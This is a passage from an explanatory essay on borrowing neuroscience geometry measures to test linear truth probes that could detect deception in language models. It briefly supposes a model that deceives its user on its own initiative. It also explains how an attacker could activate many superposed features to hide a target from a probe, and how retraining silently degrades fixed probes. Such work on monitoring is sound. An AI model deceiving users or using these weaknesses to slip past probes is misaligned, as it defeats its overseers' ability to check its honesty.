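The third principle matters when testing a truth direction by changing a model's activations. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing normally as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region, but recover if researchers destroy it permanently. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so its effect did not show what the region itself does. Pushing a model's activations along a truth direction could likewise change its answers by disturbing later layers.

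The fourth principle concerns the opposite mistake, concluding that a model doesn't use something because removing it has little effect. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, activity there soon recovered with help from the other side. It did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. A language model may also have backups. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across domains, so deleting one might have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

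The paper by Hu and colleagues is only weeks old and has apparently drawn no published reply, but an earlier paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, raised a difficulty for any such programme. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, even when researchers intervene on its activations. If so, following the five principles would rule out many bad explanations but might still leave more than one candidate. The earlier paper recommends restricting the kinds of explanation in advance and designing interventions for which the remaining candidates predict different results. The comparison between truth and the prescribed answer is a test of this kind, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results under deceptive instructions.

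He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) made an earlier case for borrowing methods from neuroscience, using deception as an example. They note that interpretability researchers have mostly looked for the parts of a network that produce deception, and have paid less attention to what lying means for an AI system and when a model is capable of it. These questions come before any measurement because the answers affect the design of the eight conditions. If a model gives a false answer because the user asked for one, as in the deceptive prompts here, it may be following instructions without trying to mislead anyone. Passing the test would then show that a probe can track truth under such instructions, but the probe might still miss a model that deceives its user on its own initiative.

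## Where the comparison between brains and models fails

A CCGP of 0.8 from a monkey's prefrontal cortex may not mean the same thing as a CCGP of 0.8 from a language model. The calculation is the same, but the data differ in ways that affect every measure in the test.

### Noise that comes from the prompts

A monkey's neurons fire differently each time it sees the same image in the same context, whereas a language model's activations are identical, apart from rounding errors, each time it reads the same text. For the model, each condition is therefore a single point unless the researcher varies the text. In Zeng and Wang's sessions, for example, the trials of one condition differ because different trials came before them. The analysis treats this variation among prompts as noise.

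The amount of variation in the data can determine how well a decoder transfers. In the three-neuron example with d = 0.9, the two coding directions for context have a cosine of 0.10. With the original noise (a standard deviation of 0.5), a decoder trained at one value is right on 61 percent of trials at the other. With a tenth of the noise and the same four means, its accuracy is above 99 percent. One researcher could therefore find poor transfer and another excellent transfer in the same model, depending on how varied their prompts are. The cosine between the coding directions, calculated from the means, does not depend on the noise if there are enough prompts, so it is worth reporting together with CCGP.

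Low noise also changes the scores from the geometric null model, which places the conditions at random. Without noise, each held-out condition falls entirely on one side of the boundary, so a split that holds out one condition per side scores 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time and 0 a quarter of the time. Averaging over 16 splits narrows this range, but adding prompts does not, because the uncertainty comes from where the conditions lie. Thousands of similar prompts for each of eight conditions therefore provide little more information than eight data points.

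The shuffle treats trials within a condition as interchangeable. This is roughly true when a monkey repeats a condition, so averaging over its trials mostly removes noise. But prompts within a condition may differ in topic, wording or length, and the model represents these differences too, so averaging over prompts can remove information that the model uses.

### Thousands of dimensions and eight points

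Shattering dimensionality (SD) is hard to interpret in a language model because there are so many more dimensions than conditions. Suppose the eight mean activities are x₁ to x₈ in a space of N dimensions, and someone labels each of them +1 or −1 in any way at all. A linear classifier reproduces the labels if

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 8

These are eight equations with N + 1 unknowns (the N weights and b). If the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane and so on, the equations have a solution whenever N is at least 7. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions. With fewer than seven, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

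2 · [C(7, 0) + C(7, 1) + … + C(7, N)]

| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labellings, out of 256 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 198 | 240 | 254 | 256 |

The corners of a cube are not in general position, which is why a flat boundary can separate so few of their dichotomies, but a tiny displacement can change this. Suppose the corners are at ±1 on three coordinates, and a fourth coordinate is +0.1 or −0.1 depending on parity. The fourth coordinate accounts for only 0.3 percent of the variance between the means. A decoder can read parity from it with an accuracy of 0.58 when the noise is 0.5, and 0.98 when the noise is 0.05. Very uniform prompts produce little noise, so a high SD measured with them may reflect differences too small to affect the model's computation.

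In practice, SD is not always near its ceiling. In Zeng and Wang's sessions without inference, ordinary decoding accuracy for context was only 0.728 after the new word, despite the thousands of dimensions. The counting argument applies only to the training points, and new prompts can produce different points. With 15 trials in each of eight conditions, a classifier can fit any labelling of all 120 trials perfectly, so its training accuracy is meaningless.

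Zeng and Wang include ordinary decoding accuracy partly to rule out that the abstract structure is an artefact of high-dimensional space. It can't rule this out, because extra dimensions make ordinary decoding easier. Their geometric null model is a better control because it keeps the number of dimensions and scrambles the arrangement.

The parallelism score (PS) has the opposite problem, because its chance values become very small. The cosine between two random directions in N dimensions has a magnitude of around 1/√N, or 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions. Real activations vary in far fewer directions. Ying and colleagues estimated about 200 for their data, which gives a typical cosine of 0.07. A null model that uses all 8,192 dimensions equally would make a cosine of 0.05 look highly significant, although it is below the typical chance value for these activations and too small to help a decoder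 much.

### Conditions nobody listed

The monkeys' task had only eight conditions. There is no complete list of the conditions a deployed model will face, and a CCGP value covers only the factors that a researcher thought to vary.

Suppose a researcher tests a truth probe across topics and instructions, but only in English. If part of the model's code for truth reverses in another language, as it did under deceptive instructions in the earlier example, the probe can swap true and false in that language. CCGP would still be high for every factor tested, because all the test data are in English.

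Adding factors soon becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a prompt make 1,048,576 conditions. A developer could instead draw new conditions at random from real traffic and label them. If the probe works in all of 300 independently drawn conditions, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 percent of the conditions in that traffic. But this gives no protection against an attacker who searches for the conditions where the probe fails, or against a kind of deception that has not yet appeared.

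The contrast with neuroscience comes partly from experimental design. Animals outside the laboratory don't face a list of conditions either, and some experiments are already less restricted. In the chasing game studied by Chericoni and colleagues, positions changed continuously, and the analysts chose to divide them into left and right. In *The shape of our thoughts*, the team that studied epilepsy patients plans to use richer and more naturalistic tasks. Neuroscientists who use such tasks will also have to decide which factors to hold out.

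### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Researchers in both fields find neurons that respond to several things, but they usually explain them differently. Neuroscientists emphasise mixed selectivity, which can spread a few variables across a larger number of dimensions. In the memory task with 24 conditions, three variables filled 24 dimensions. Interpretability researchers emphasise superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions.

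Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then restore it:

h = Wx, restored list = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. When the features were sparse (each usually absent), the network stored more of them along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up part of the others. The ReLU and a negative b can remove small amounts of interference, and sparse features rarely interfere because they are rarely present together. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

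Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and h is the first minus the second. A linear classifier for the first feature, trained when the second is absent, has a threshold of 0.5:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | h | Classifier's answer for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | absent |
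| present | absent | 1 | present |
| absent | present | −1 | absent |
| present | present | 0 | absent (wrong) |

Adding feature 1 raises h by 1 whether or not feature 2 is present, so the two coding directions are parallel. But the classifier performs at chance when feature 2 is present, because the threshold is in the wrong place. If each feature is independently present in 1 percent of inputs, this hardly matters, because they occur together in only 1 in 10,000 inputs. A balanced test gives all four conditions equal weight, which makes the code look much worse than it is in normal use.

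The example also shows why a feature can be present even when a linear readout scores low. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear regression explains at most half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 99 percent of the variance when each feature is present in 1 percent of inputs. The threshold helps the classifier in a similar way.

Nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition can each occur without the other. The third neuron in the worked example responded to the combination of context and value, but it had a dimension to itself, so there was no superposition. Superposition doesn't require nonlinear mixing, because every unit of h is a weighted sum of features. It does require some linear mixing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond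 to several features.

Linear mixing can also occur without superposition. The rotated square, for example, keeps its coding directions at right angles, and CCGP can't distinguish it from a square whose neurons have pure selectivity. Overlapping codes can also arise without a shortage of neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), a network had 16 first-layer neurons for a task with eight clauses, enough for one neuron per clause, but training still produced overlapping codes.

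Some researchers stress what the two fields share. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine methods for recovering sparse signals with results on when a network's hidden variables can be identified, and connect both to biological neural coding. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* suggests that compressing many features into few neurons may help explain the success of both biological and artificial networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for neurons responding to unrelated features, but distinguishes this property from superposition.

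Shi and colleagues stress the differences between mixed selectivity and superposition. Analyses of mixed selectivity usually give every variable a value on every trial, while models of superposition assume that most features are absent. The benefits also differ. Nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout classify combinations of variables, but mixing can make the individual variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Orhan and Ma in which one kind of mixing lowered accuracy more than cutting the neurons' responsiveness in half did. That analysis excluded negative mixing weights and readouts with a ReLU, so its result does not apply directly to the toy networks.

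When interpreting these experiments, it is safer to start from the differences between brains and models. The memory study had 237 neurons and only 24 conditions, so it could not have shown that the neurons stored more features than there were neurons. A test with eight conditions can't show this in a language model either, because the eight condition means differ along at most seven dimensions.

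Superposition still matters for transfer, because features that the researcher never varied can interfere with a probe. Suppose the target feature raises a probe's score by 1, and 100 other features each change it by 0.05. If their signs are random, the total interference is typically about 0.5. An attacker who activates 100 features that all lower the score reduces it by 5, which easily hides the target. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to small adversarial changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They expect the link to adversarial examples to hold in real networks, but are much less certain that the particular geometry of the toy networks will.

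### What later layers can read

A linear decoder is a simplified model of a neuron that receives input from other neurons. This model can be unrealistic when recordings are pooled. For example, the 494 hippocampal neurons in Courellis's analysis came from different patients, so no single neuron could have received input from all of them.

In a transformer, a unit in the next layer literally takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues argue that linear representations are the natural format for such networks because most of their computation is linear. A linear probe is therefore at least as natural a model of one transformer unit as of one neuron.

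A whole layer can compute more than a single unit can. Attention multiplies a linear readout of one token by a linear readout of another, and the product can depend on a combination of variables that no linear probe on a single token could detect. Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a probe on the unscaled activations may rely on a difference in vector length that is removed before the next layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* argues that assuming linearity gives only a partial understanding of a nonlinear network.

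More powerful decoders may have the opposite fault of recovering features that are present in the activations but out of reach of the next layer. Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different decoders need to recover k features that are present at once. For a single linear map that has to work on every such combination, the number grows almost as fast as k². For methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations, it grows roughly in proportion to k, but these methods solve an optimisation problem for every input, which one layer of a transformer doesn't normally do.

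A linear probe may also find a combination that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and others in which each ReLU unit receives a random subset of yes-or-no features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. For any pair of features, averaging the units connected to both gives a linear readout of whether both are present. This works for every pair, whether or not a later layer uses that combination. The mathematical guarantee requires impractically wide layers when there are many features, but the construction shows that nonlinear mixing and superposition can work together.

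A probe's results also depend on which tokens it reads. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a conference report by a neuroscientist, describes Anthropic's finding that emotion representations in a language model follow the emotion relevant to the current token. The researchers found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity. A decoder for a monkey's context can average over 900 milliseconds because the context lasts for many trials, but averaging over a model's tokens can dilute a variable that is present at only a few of them, as happened with attacks hidden in long prompts.

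### Training after the probe

CCGP measures how well newly trained decoders transfer, whereas a deployed probe has fixed weights. Further training of the model can therefore make the probe less accurate without changing CCGP. Suppose an update turns the coding direction for a variable by 60 degrees, towards a direction that carried no information before, and later layers adapt. A new decoder works as well as before, but the old probe detects only half of the difference between the two classes. An accuracy of 0.98 would fall to 0.84, and a turn of 90 degrees would reduce it to chance.

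Training can also change the format, as it did when Zeng and Wang fine-tuned their models on the reversal task. Learning had a similar effect in the monkeys that Wójcik and colleagues recorded.

A model's weights change only when someone trains it, and the developer can keep the earlier version, whereas neuroscientists have no earlier copy of a brain to compare. Researchers can run both versions of a model on the same prompts to measure how far a coding direction has moved and check whether a probe trained on the earlier version still works.

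### What is easier in a model

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists several advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, with no measurement noise, and return later to the same neurons. They know the strength of every connection and can silence or edit any part. Researchers in different places can also study the same network.

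Researchers can record a language model's activations completely, which avoids some of the compromises in the brain studies. Bernardi and colleagues kept only neurons with at least 15 usable trials in each condition and combined responses recorded at different moments. In a language model, every coordinate comes from the same forward pass on the same prompt, so a decoder can account for how the coordinates vary together.

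Access to the weights allows a test that the recordings could not provide. A researcher can compare a probe's direction with the input weights of every unit in the next layer to find units that might take input from it. The comparison needs a chance level because a layer may have tens of thousands of units, and some could align with the probe by chance. Among 30,000 random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the largest cosine with any given probe would be between 0.04 and 0.05. A unit with a larger cosine would be a candidate for an intervention, but the cosine would not prove that the model uses the variable.

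Intervention could also settle a question that the recordings left open, namely whether decisions about combinations depend on nonlinear mixing. For two variables that are each +1 or −1, let f₊₋ be the mean activity when the first is +1 and the second −1, and so on. The interaction is

m = (f₊₊ − f₊₋ − f₋₊ + f₋₋) / 4

In the three-neuron example, m is (0, 0, d). A researcher could subtract m from a model's activations when the two variables have the same sign and add it when they differ. This removes the interaction from the means but preserves the average response to each variable, as a test of the readout argument requires. The researcher would also have to add random vectors of the same length as a control. Later layers might recreate the interaction.

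Exact repetition makes measurements of one model very precise, but it doesn't show whether other models would give the same results. In the reinforcement-learning simulations by Bernardi and colleagues, the geometry varied between training runs. To generalize about a type of model, a researcher therefore needs several independently trained ones, which is expensive for large language models.

These advantages can also help neuroscience. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) points out that there is little empirical evidence that neuroscientists' common analysis tools quickly find what they are meant to find, and proposes testing these tools on artificial networks. For example, a researcher could train 36 small networks on the patients' task, read 14 units from each and pool the units, much as Courellis pooled neurons across sessions. Comparing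 the pooled geometry with each network's complete geometry would show how much pooling distorts CCGP and PS.

Outside researchers have this access only to models with public weights, so Zeng and Wang could not measure the geometry of the proprietary models.
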